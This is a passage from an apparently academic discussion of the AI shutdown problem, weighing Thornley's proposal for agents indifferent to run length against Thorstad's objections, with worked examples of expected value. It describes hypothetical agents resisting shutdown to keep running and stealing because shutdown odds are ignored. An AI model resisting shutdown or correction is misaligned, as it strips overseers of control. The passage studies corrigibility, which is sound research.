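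Survival can also be evidence of the agent's own strength. An agent that resists shutdown and is still running may conclude that it can make many more paperclips than it thought, and this can make resisting score higher. Thornley replies that an agent that allows shutdown and is still running has evidence that people are willing to let it work, and that this evidence should usually matter more.

### Replies to Thornley's proposal

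Ignoring the chance of shutdown makes an agent reckless. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Honest work carries a 1% chance of an early shutdown, and theft carries a 99% chance. If the agent survives, it earns another $100. Honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3, but the agent steals because theft yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down, since it will not resist, and retrain it to dislike stealing.

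Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares such agents to a tax-dodger. Whether or not he is going to jail, the tax-dodger would rather not have paid his taxes, so he concludes that he should not pay. This is a mistake because paying makes jail less likely.

The comparison is slightly unfair if it is meant to show that Thornley's agent reasons badly. The tax-dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas Thornley's agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so the agent makes no mistake given its preferences.

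The comparison works better as an objection to the agent's usefulness. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps, or five if the player presses a button, and the longer game offers more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length picks a length at random, however many coins the longer game offers. If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 100, the agent collects 50.5 coins on average, when it could have collected 100.

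*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a related criticism of one approach to shutdown, which treats persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed even when it is very unlikely. Any design with fixed weights on run lengths is open to a similar objection. If a shutdown command fails one time in ten thousand, the agent gives the continuing run as much weight as it would if failure were common.

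Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as hard as Thornley's earlier work suggests. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects without a press will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad objects that this describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that learns from the request may come to prefer shutting down.

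In the running example, suppose that letting the agent continue is worth 8 if its build is sound and −10 if it is faulty, and that shutting down is worth 0. Before any request, continuing is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. If people ask for a shutdown exactly when they would have stopped the agent, the request raises the agent's credence in a fault to 0.158/0.246 = 0.64. Continuing is then worth about −3.6, so the agent shuts down without any penalty or compensation.

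For an agent that supposes the request by a do-operation, continuing still looks worth 4.4, and it obeys only because of the penalty.

Thorstad's solution works only if the agent cares about the harm a fault would do. Thorstad grants that Thornley's side could assume agents with little concern for what people want, but asks for an argument that such agents are likely. Conditioning on the request might change such an agent's beliefs about the fault without changing what it does, in which case the penalty would still be needed.
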